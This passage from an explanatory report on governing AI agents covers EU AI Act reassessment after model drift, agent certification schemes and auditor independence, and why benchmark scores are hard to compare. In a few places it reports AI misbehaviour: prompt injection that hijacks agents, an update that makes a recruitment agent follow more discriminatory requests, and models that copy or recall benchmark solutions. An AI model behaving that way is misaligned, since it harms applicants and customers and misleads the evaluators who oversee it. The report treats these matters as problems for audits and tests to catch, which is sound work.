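An assessment describes an agent at one moment, but agents change often. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if it happens after the system reaches the market and meets both of these conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or it alters the intended purpose.

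For systems that continue to learn, the provider can determine changes in advance and document them at the first assessment. Those changes then don't require a new assessment.

The test is easiest to apply to a change of purpose. If an employer starts to use a recruitment agent to decide whom to dismiss, the earlier assessment no longer fits. Most changes to agents are less obvious:

| Change to the recruitment agent | Why it might affect compliance |
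|---|---|
| New model version | It may rank the same applicants differently |
| New tool that sends rejection emails | A recruiter may no longer see a rejection before the applicant does |
| New instruction to prefer unbroken careers | It may disadvantage people who took parental leave |
| Stored memory of whom recruiters invited | The agent may gradually copy the recruiters' prejudices |

Somebody decides to make each of the first three changes, so a company can require a check before the release. Changes to memory are harder to check because they happen without a release. On Friday the agent has the same model, tools and instructions as on Monday, but its memory has changed because it has handled 400 more applications.

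The word "affects" is also hard to apply. If a change lowers accuracy from 92% to 90%, whether it affects compliance depends on what level of accuracy was "appropriate" in the first place. A provider that set its threshold at 85% can say that the change did not affect compliance.

Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. An employer that rewrites the agent's instructions could therefore take on the duties of Articles 9 to 15 without realising it. The maker and the employer should agree beforehand which changes each may make.

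### Agents that drift

Drift is a gradual change in behaviour that no single decision explains. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements. One can set out the case for this as follows:

1. The conformity assessment applies to a particular version of the agent, used for a stated purpose.
2. The provider must recognise changes that affect compliance and assess the agent again.
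3. A provider that can't trace how the agent's behaviour has changed can't tell whether such a change has happened.
4. It therefore can't show that the agent now in use meets the requirements.

The logging draft supports the third step. For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its purpose. An agent with untraceable drift fails this requirement almost by definition.

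The conclusion is therefore sound, but it applies only to changes that are "untraceable". A provider can keep the model version constant, keep a dated copy of every instruction, and save the agent's memory each night. It can then run the same test applications on Monday's and Friday's copies and compare the results. These steps at least make the agent's changes traceable, though they cost money, and an agent whose provider resets its memory after every bad result will learn less.

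The provider also has to distinguish drift from chance. Suppose an agent scores 90% on one sample of 1,000 applications and 88% on another. If nothing about the agent has changed, a difference of two percentage points or more will still occur about 15% of the time. The provider will waste much of its effort if it investigates every such difference, but it will miss slow drift if it ignores them all.

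If a model's supplier changes the model without announcing it, the agent's provider may be unable to explain a change in the agent's behaviour, even with complete records of its own software. The Digital Omnibus requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. A provider of a high-risk agent should use that agreement to insist on fixed model versions and notice of changes.

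### Sameness by declared measures

A philosophical proposal offers a more general test. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, starts from a theory about artefacts, according to which a thing's identity depends on its function and its context more than on its parts. Ferrario describes an AI system by three elements:

- its function, such as ranking job applicants;
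- its trustworthiness profile, the documented list of commitments it has to meet, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability;
- its trustworthiness level, a measure of how well it meets them at a given time.

A system remains the same system over time if none of the three changes. Two systems in use at the same time, such as copies at two hospitals, are the same system if they match on all three.

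Ferrario's main example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a respiratory disease outbreak, the provider retrains it nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, but clinicians notice that different patients now receive explanations that are no use to their families. The provider, which has sold licences to twelve institutions, says it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

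Under Ferrario's test, the new constraints and explanations change the profile, so the original system no longer exists unless its documentation provided for such changes. This seems right. The test also gives the two sides a concrete basis for argument, since they can compare the documented commitments with the current ones. The Act's definition gives a similar result because it also depends on what the provider planned. Ferrario adds a requirement that providers report the commitments and levels in a standard, auditable form.

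Ferrario presents the test as a conceptual aid, not a validated procedure, and it would need changes to serve as one. Requiring exactly equal levels is too strict, because an unchanged agent rarely gets exactly the same score twice, and it would also turn every improvement into a new system. The obvious remedy is to allow a tolerance, but small declines can add up. If each update may lower a score by one point, ten updates that each lower it by 0.9 points will all pass, although the agent ends up 9 points worse. The provider should therefore compare every version with the one it originally assessed, not with the previous one.

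The level can also hide a loss on one commitment behind a gain on another, because Ferrario combines them all into one signal.

### An update that leaves accuracy alone

Suppose a provider switches its recruitment agent to a new version of its model. The provider tests the old and new versions on 1,000 applications that experts have already judged, and on 200 improper requests in which a manager asks the agent, for example, to exclude applicants because of age or pregnancy.

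| | Assessed version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Improper requests refused | 196 of 200 (98%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

Whether the Act requires this agent to be assessed again depends on the provider's documentation, although most people would say it should be. The update left the agent's purpose and accuracy unchanged. If the provider's risk management file lists refusals as a safeguard against discrimination, the update has weakened that safeguard, and compliance with Article 9 is in doubt. If the file never mentions refusals, the provider can more easily argue that nothing relevant has changed, even though applicants face the same danger in both cases.

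The first condition is also unclear. If the provider wrote in its original assessment that it would adopt new model versions, it planned the update but not the drop in refusals, and the definition doesn't settle which of these is "the change".

Nannini and colleagues' argument does not rule out this agent, because the provider knows what it changed and has measured the effect. The argument would apply if the model's supplier had made the switch without announcing it and the provider had tested only accuracy. The provider would then have measured 90% accuracy both times and had no reason to look further.

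Ferrario's test gives the right answer only if the profile includes refusals and gives them enough weight. With equal weights, the combined level falls from 94% to 82.5%, which is more than any sensible tolerance would allow. If accuracy carries 90% of the weight, the level falls only from 90.8% to 88.5%, and the updated agent would count as the same agent under a tolerance of three points. If the profile lists only accuracy, the level does not change.

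The unchanged accuracy may still be misleading, because the 900 correct judgments may not concern the same 900 people. The update could have corrected 60 mistakes and introduced 60 new ones, and the total would not show if most of the new ones were rejections of women returning from parental leave. The provider should compare the two versions' judgments for each applicant and each group.

Both tests would work better if the provider declared separate limits in its first assessment. It could state that it may replace the model as long as agreement with the experts stays above 88% and the agent refuses at least 97% of improper requests, both measured on the original test set. The update would then clearly fall outside the plan, and the provider would have to restore the old model or assess the agent again. But the provider chooses the limits. If it had promised only that the agent would refuse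 half of the improper requests, the updated agent would pass, and no European standard yet contains a figure that an authority could use to object.

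## Certificates, and who may issue them

A company that wants outside confirmation of its agent's quality can already get it from private schemes, without waiting for the European standards. Suppose the online shop rents its refund agent from a vendor whose website shows badges for ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the vendor's organisation, SOC 2 covers the controls around its service, and AIUC-1 covers the agent itself.

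| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An organisation's management system for AI | A service provider's controls over its information system | A named agent or group of agents |
| Evidence | Policies, records, interviews | The provider's description of its system; tests of its controls | Policies, code, configuration, logs; tests of the agent |
| How long it lasts | Normally three years, with a shorter audit every year | Covers a past date or period; buyers usually expect a new report each year | 12 months, with new tests at least every three months |
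| A buyer may infer | The vendor has routines for managing AI risks and follows them | The listed controls existed and, in some reports, worked | The agent had the required safeguards and went through the tests |
| A buyer may not infer | That any particular agent behaves well | That the controls prevent the agent's mistakes | How often the agent fails, or that it is safe as the buyer has set it up |

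### The organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes an audit in two stages. In Stage 1, which typically takes one or two days, the auditor reads documents and meets the people responsible. In Stage 2, usually 4 to 12 weeks later, the auditor tests whether the management system works in practice. If more than six months pass between the stages, the auditor may have to repeat Stage 1.

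In Stage 2, an auditor might pick a recent complaint about the refund agent and check that the right person investigated it and recorded a decision. The vendor could still pass if the decision was to accept a small number of refunds to strangers, because the standard lets the organisation decide which risks are acceptable. Like a certificate for EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, this certificate contains no measurement of the agent.

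### The service: SOC 2

For a SOC 2 report, licensed independent accountants assess the controls over an organisation's information systems against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), as *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) explains. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

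A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion, so strictly speaking nobody is "SOC 2 certified". A Type 2 report also lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions. The shop should ask for the full report, because a badge can't show that, for example, the vendor's former employees kept their passwords for a month.

SOC 2 is criticised as evidence about agents mainly because it has no common criteria for AI. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, existing certifications do not cover risks such as prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent) and unauthorised actions by agents. Providers choose their own controls to satisfy the general criteria, so one that includes regular tests of its agent against hidden instructions and one that lists only passwords, backups and staff training could both receive a clean report.

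The AICPA is revising the criteria, and the public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). It has also proposed new rules on how a provider must describe its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). If a vendor's description covers its database and payment software but leaves out the agent, a reader can learn nothing about the agent from the accountant's opinion.

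### The agent: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the only one of the three that requires anyone to test the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. In July 2026 the company answered a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and attached the text of its standard. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists 51 active requirements in six domains, as of the release of 15 July:

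| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Prevent unauthorised actions by the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of the system's activity |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

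Other sources give different totals. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 "controls", though for the January 2026 version, and *What to Make of AIUC-1* gives more than 50. The terms also differ, because AIUC calls the 51 entries "requirements" and uses "controls" for the several measures listed under each.

AIUC's filing describes at least five of the 51 requirements as optional, so at most 46 are mandatory. How many of those apply depends on the agent. A requirement about secure patterns in generated code, for instance, would not apply to the refund agent. AIUC keeps the full list of mandatory and optional requirements in its online registry.

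A vendor could obtain the certificate without flagging high-risk outputs for human review or letting users pause, stop or redirect the agent. Both requirements are optional, though they are among the most relevant to human control. The other three optional requirements cover monitoring across risk categories, a quality management system and transparency documents such as model cards.

"Reliability" also has a narrower meaning here than in engineering. The four requirements in that domain are about invented information and tool calls. None requires a tester to repeat a task to see whether the agent succeeds every time.

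### How an agent gets the certificate

The process starts with choosing which agents to assess. According to a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, a company with several agents usually begins with the riskiest, and the process typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff help the company identify gaps in its policies, documents and safeguards, and then close them.

An outside auditor accredited by AIUC assesses the controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material and then issues the certificate. The audit firm Sensiba says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. The auditor does not have to take part in that testing. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* states that BSI, the British standards and certification organisation, carries out only the audit of operational controls.

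Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says on its *AIUC-1 Certification* page that the certificate is valid for 12 months if testing continues at least every three months. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, which helps it keep up with new attacks. But a certificate issued in July 2026 could still be on a vendor's website in June 2027, after three further revisions. The shop should ask which release the auditor used and when the last test took place.

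An agent can also change between tests. Under AIUC-1, the company must define which changes need formal approval. One suggested trigger is a 10% rise or fall in the agent's test results. A drop from 100% to 92% in the share of refunds with an identity check would not meet that threshold. The company can set a stricter limit, but the trigger leads only to an internal approval. In its filing, AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess the affected parts of an agent after material changes to its model, instructions, tools or permissions.

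### One requirement, from wording to evidence

The filing includes an example very close to the shop's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. Under requirement D003, the company must restrict unsafe tool calls, and under D004, it must have outside experts test those restrictions.

| Item | Evidence | What it could look like for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
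| D003.1 | Configuration for authorising and validating tool calls | A list of permitted tools, with the payment tool's settings |
| D003.2 | Rate or transaction limits | The $100 limit |
| D003.3 | Records of tool calls | A log of every attempted refund |
| D003.4 (supplemental) | Human approval for sensitive actions | The approval step for larger refunds |
| D004.1 | Report on tool-call testing | Results of an outside tester's attempts to obtain improper refunds |

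D004 requires experts to test, at least every three months, whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information, or makes decisions beyond its intended scope. AIUC lists three controls under this requirement: the company should appoint qualified assessors and keep records of their qualifications and independence, ensure that testing follows its own list of risks, and document the scope, results and any fixes. myctrl.tools, an unofficial copy of the standard, marks D004 as mandatory and lists only one piece of evidence, the report on tool-call testing.

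Neither the requirement nor its controls set a minimum number of attempts or a maximum number of failures. A report on 20 attempts could satisfy the wording just as a report on 2,000 could. An agent that paid out improperly in 3 of 100 attempts could also satisfy it, as long as the company documented the failures and what it did about them. AIUC may apply stricter pass marks in its own tests, but a buyer can't find them in the text of the requirement.

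The company's list of risks also limits what the tester looks for. For the $180 claim that an agent settled with two $90 refunds, the vendor could show a correctly configured $100 limit as evidence for D003.2. The outside test would reveal the problem only if somebody had thought of split refunds. D003.3 requires records of tool calls but doesn't require anyone other than the vendor to write them, so an auditor still needs the payment company's ledger to check whether the log omits a refund.

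AIUC's advice to financial institutions goes further than D004. For the refund case, AIUC recommends a report with the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs and retests, remaining risk and conditions of approval. It also says the institution, not the assessor, must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A shop could ask its vendor for the same report.

### What certified companies disclose

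Announcements by certified companies contain few results. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, "demonstrating robustness for enterprise deployment". That is the number of tests run, and it would be the same if the agents had failed 58 of them, or about 1%.

Even with no failures, the total of 5,835 tests would be weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes to about 417 per category if spread evenly. If the tests were independent, 417 runs without a failure would support a failure rate below about 0.7% in that category, under those test conditions. A buyer could do this calculation properly with the failure rate and number of tests for each category.

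Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its agents had passed an assessment by the audit firm Schellman, and that the certification "validates" that they operate safely. AIUC itself claims less for certification, stating in its filing that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety.

ElevenLabs calls itself the first certified voice AI company, Fieldguide the first certified platform for audit and advisory work, and the accounting software company BlackLine the first for "agentic financial operations" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These claims are only about timing, so a buyer can't use them to judge test results.

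A certificate for a vendor's agent may also not apply to the agent as the shop uses it. If the vendor tested its agent with a $50 refund limit and read-only access to customer accounts, and the shop then raises the limit and lets the agent edit accounts, the tests covered a different set-up. AIUC says of banks that a provider's certificate may inform a buyer's checks but doesn't show that the buyer has configured the agent properly.

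### The accountants join in

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly tests. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) presents the offering to accountants as something to look for when they choose AI tools.

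An accountant can check whether the vendor controls who may change the agent's instructions, and a technical tester can check whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email. Combining the two checks makes sense because a serious weakness in either area could lead to improper refunds.

It only partly answers the criticism of SOC 2. The requirements for agents come from AIUC-1, so a vendor with an ordinary SOC 2 report has still not had to meet any common AI criteria. "Comprehensive" also overstates the coverage. Neither AIUC-1 nor SOC 2 requires measuring whether the staff who approve large refunds catch the improper ones, or whether a wrongly refused customer can get the decision reversed.

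### Who checks the auditors

The three schemes differ in how many separate organisations take part.

| Role | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC |
| Examines the company | A certification body | An independent accounting firm | An accredited auditor for the controls, AIUC for the technical tests |
| Issues the result | The certification body | The accounting firm | AIUC |
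| Checks the examiner | An accreditation body | Licensing authorities and other accountants | AIUC accredits the auditors |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025 according to the AI Governance Handbook, sets the rules for bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors must know, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. An accreditation body checks whether a certification body meets these requirements. Schellman says it was the first certification body that ANAB, the American accreditation body, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers should look for this accreditation, because a firm can also sell certificates without it. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't apply to audits of individual agents, so it offers no protection against a poor AIUC-1 audit.

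Accountants also review one another's work. CertPro, a compliance firm, reports that the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of SOC 2 peer reviews from June 2026. The US telecommunications agency NTIA recorded similar proposals for AI auditors, including professional licences, ethical standards and inspections.

None of this guarantees that an auditor understands agents. An accountant may be good at tracing 1,000 refunds through a ledger but not know how to write a prompt that makes an agent ignore its refund limit. A security tester may be able to write the prompt but not trace the refunds. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that AI audits need both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of a system. This suggests that an audit report should name who assessed which part.

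### What the auditor can see

A competent auditor can do little without access. The Journal of Accountancy notes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check whether their proprietary software is reliable, secure and free of harmful bias. Two auditors of the shop's refund agent could both truthfully call their work an independent audit, even if they had different access. One who can only chat with the agent may learn from 300 test conversations how it usually responds, while one who has the payment ledger and the identity records can check every refund paid in March.

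*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Accountants already distinguish "limited assurance", which may rest largely on questions and comparisons, from "reasonable assurance", which takes more extensive testing and justifies more confidence. For AI audits, a stated level would help readers tell an audit conducted only through chat from one with access to the ledger. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for auditors to have deep, secure and timely access. Security matters because an auditor's copy of a company's model or customer records gives thieves another target.

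### Independence and payment

Under Desai's test of independence, a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is reviewing. This test raises some doubt about AIUC, which, by the Cloud Security Alliance's account, helps a company close its gaps, then later runs the technical tests and decides whether to issue the certificate. Suppose AIUC's staff advise a vendor to enforce the refund limit in the payment tool. If the limit turns out to be easy to evade, AIUC has to fail a safeguard that it recommended.

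The outside auditor is a partial check, because someone other than AIUC examines the controls. But AIUC decides which auditors to accredit, and an auditor that depends on AIUC-1 work has a reason not to embarrass AIUC. It would help if an outside body accredited AIUC-1 auditors, and if different organisations had to do the advising, testing and certifying.

All three schemes have a conflict of interest, because the company being audited normally hires and pays the auditor. A vendor can choose the auditor most likely to approve its agent, and an auditor known for rejecting agents may lose business. *Frontier AI Auditing* devotes an appendix to the risks of this "auditee pays" model and to alternatives.

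Several customers could instead commission an audit together, in a pooled audit. The Financial Stability Board's draft practices for banks discuss pooled audits, according to AIUC. If 200 shops that rent the same refund agent each contributed $500, they would have $100,000 for an audit that none of them could afford alone. The auditor would then work for the people who rely on the result. The vendor would still have to agree to open its systems, which it is more likely to do for 200 customers than for one.

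### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). The signatories call it "morally binding", so it creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves.

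Desai objects that the accord calls for outside assessment without defining who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, one developer could have its model evaluated by a firm that helped write its safety controls, giving the firm two weeks with a public version. Another could give an unconnected team three months with its internal records. Both could report that they had fulfilled the commitment.

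The accord also leaves the response to a bad result mainly to the developer. Its internal teams deal with the risks that assessors find, and an independent committee of its board oversees the findings and the response. This can work if the committee receives the assessor's original findings. But if the developer has already persuaded the assessor to soften them or narrow the scope of the assessment, the committee may never learn how serious the problem was.

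Some of the accord's most prominent critics run or work for audit firms. Schellman sells AI audits and is an accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 and the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules for auditors. He acknowledges the business interest, arguing that such rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

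This interest doesn't undermine the complaint that the accord lacks a definition, which anyone can check by reading the accord, but it is a reason for caution about the remedy. Minimum qualifications and accreditation would keep out incompetent auditors, but they would also favour firms that already have the credentials and might raise prices. Desai recognises part of this problem and warns that audits must remain affordable for smaller developers.

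Congress could settle some of these questions by law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which dates from June and is still a discussion draft, has a section on audits by "independent verification organizations".

### Whether an insurer makes a good certifier

The most unusual feature of AIUC's scheme is its connection to insurance. ElevenLabs says certification gave access to insurance for the agents its customers deploy. The argument for this connection is that an insurer has to pay when an agent causes a loss, so an insurer that certifies careless agents will lose money. An ordinary auditor may lose some reputation after a failure but rarely pays the victims. Insurers also collect claims data, from which they could learn over time which safeguards prevent losses.

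This argument works best if the organisation that issues the certificate also pays for the losses. AIUC doesn't specify in its filing's statement of interest what share of the losses, if any, it would pay. A buyer should therefore ask who pays when a certified agent causes a loss, and what AIUC earns from the policy.

An invented example shows how a certifier's incentives depend on its share of the losses. A certifier earns $36,000 from a $30,000 certificate fee and a 15% commission on a $40,000 insurance policy. The agent is risky, with expected insured losses of $100,000 a year. A company that received the fee and the whole premium but carried all the losses would expect to lose $30,000, so it would have good reason to refuse the certificate or demand repairs. A certifier that carried only 10% of the losses would expect to gain $26,000. It would have to carry more than 36% before it expected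 to lose money by certifying the agent.

A separate insurer that carries most of the losses still has an interest in strict tests, and it could stop working with the certifier if claims were high. But this pressure is slow, because some losses only become visible months or years after the certificate is issued. An insurer can also cover a risky agent at a higher premium, so having insurance doesn't show that an agent is safe.

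An insurer also cares only about losses that lead to claims. If the refund agent pays $50,000 to fraudsters, the shop may file a claim. If it wrongly refuses $40 to each of 1,000 customers, most of them will probably give up, and the shop will save money. An insurer therefore has a strong motive to test for fraud but hardly any to test for wrongful refusals, which are the failures that a human-centred standard should catch.

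The insurance connection is a good reason to expect careful tests for costly failures only if AIUC bears a substantial share of the losses. Otherwise, its motive to issue certificates could easily be stronger than its motive to test carefully. AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest in the spread of outside assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". For example, if every certified refund agent has passed the same tests and those tests omit split refunds, all of the agents may have the same weakness. If AIUC or the insurers published how often certified agents cause losses compared with similar uncertified agents, these claims data could show whether the certificate is worth anything.

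## Why results are hard to compare between agents

Suppose the online shop is choosing between two refund agents. Vendor X advertises that its agent handled 96% of test conversations correctly, and Vendor Y advertises 91%. The shop can compare these figures only if the vendors tested under the same conditions, and here they did not:

| Condition | Vendor X | Vendor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 conversations it wrote itself | 500 conversations with past customers |
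| Tools | A tidy test database | A copy of a real shop's database |
| Permissions | Refunds up to $500 without approval | Refunds up to $100 without approval |
| Budget | No limit | Two minutes per conversation |
| Attempts | Best of three | One |
| Grading | Final state of the database | Final state and order of the steps |

Every difference in this invented example makes Vendor X's test easier, and the number of attempts alone could explain its lead. If one success in three independent attempts is enough, a score of 96% could mean a single-attempt success rate anywhere from 66% to 96%. The rate is 66% if all conversations are equally hard (1 − 0.342³ = 96%) and 96% if the agent always fails the same conversations.

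### One model, two scores

An agent's score can depend more on its scaffold than on the model's reasoning. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the model scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning switched off.

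Many news reports compared the newer model's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had also printed the comparison, later explained that Sol's figure came from the standard scaffold. When both models use that scaffold, the gap is 55 points instead of 92. The newer model is still far better, but more than a third of the reported gap came from the software around it. Sol would also have gained from a different scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once the scaffold retained its reasoning and condensed its history.

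One remedy is to run every model in the same scaffold. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* does this with Terminus-2, whose only tool is a command line. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but customers buy an agent with its vendor's scaffold, and a common scaffold may suit some models better than others. In a compromise described in *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI uses a simple scaffold with editing tools in the styles of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and also reports results from the companies' own coding agents.

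Safety comparisons have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other leading model tested. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI used a generic scaffold and left out the automatic review and confirmation rules that its products normally include. A buyer therefore can't tell from this result which company's product is safest with its usual protections in place.

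It is also hard to tell why scores improve over time. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects in which human judges rate an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer models ran with stronger scaffolds, so the better model accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

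Results with the same benchmark name can come from different tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source Python software. Epoch AI runs 484 of them, because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. The effect is usually tiny. GPT-5 Mini's score, for example, would fall from 59.9% on all 500 tasks to 59.8% on Epoch AI's 484. In principle, though, a model that solves 80% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9% on all 500. Epoch AI's upgrade of its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 had a larger effect. Scores rose significantly, so results from before and after the upgrade are not comparable.

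### Faulty tasks and graders

Even when two agents take the same test, the test itself can be faulty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) to identify invalid tasks, which a capable agent can't solve or an incapable one can, and invalid graders, whose verdicts don't match what the agent achieved. According to the paper, such faults can overstate or understate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimation of performance by 33%.

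An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the source of several results on compliance and reliability. In many of these tasks, the agent should refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged, as does an empty reply. If another agent scores 60% and passes every task that the idle agent passes, it has solved only 35% of the remaining tasks (22 of every 62). Testers should run an agent that does nothing and publish its score next to the others.

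Faults in benchmark tasks can also make agents look worse. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the task description, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description never mentioned. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.

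The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI selected. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. If no agent could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Score differences between the leading agents would then be a poor measure of their ability.

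OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and retracted the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these under human supervision and judged 200 broken (27.4%). Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). They found overly strict tests, vague or misleading descriptions, and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this last fault the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1%.

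OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, audited the full set of tasks and judged 15% to 24% unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they include tasks that are too easy to pass. Excluding those leaves roughly 23% to 25%, near the top of the post's range. OpenAI uses such results in decisions about safety and deployment, so a faulty test could also lead a company to underestimate what its model can do.

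### Test material seen in training

A model trained on a test's answers has an advantage that won't carry over to new work. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to this problem because its tasks and their solutions come from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data.

To look for signs of this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the official solutions and might have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

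Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. If a test accepts only one arbitrary name, a model that has memorised the name passes, while a better programmer that has never seen the task fails. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the software had gained such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were supposed to be almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score over the previous six months. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it.

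An agent can also find the answers during the test. The company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI prevents this in its own tests by deleting the later change history and blocking network access. A tester who does neither may report a higher score for the same agent.

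In MAC-Bench, Zhao and colleagues use language models to write new scenarios for each test so that agents can't memorise them. Agents tested in different months therefore face different scenarios, and one set may be harder. It would be fairer to generate one batch, run every agent on it within a few days and then retire it. But an agent released the following month would need a new batch, and the testers would have to rerun some of the old agents on it to check whether it was equally hard.

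### Agents that recognise a test

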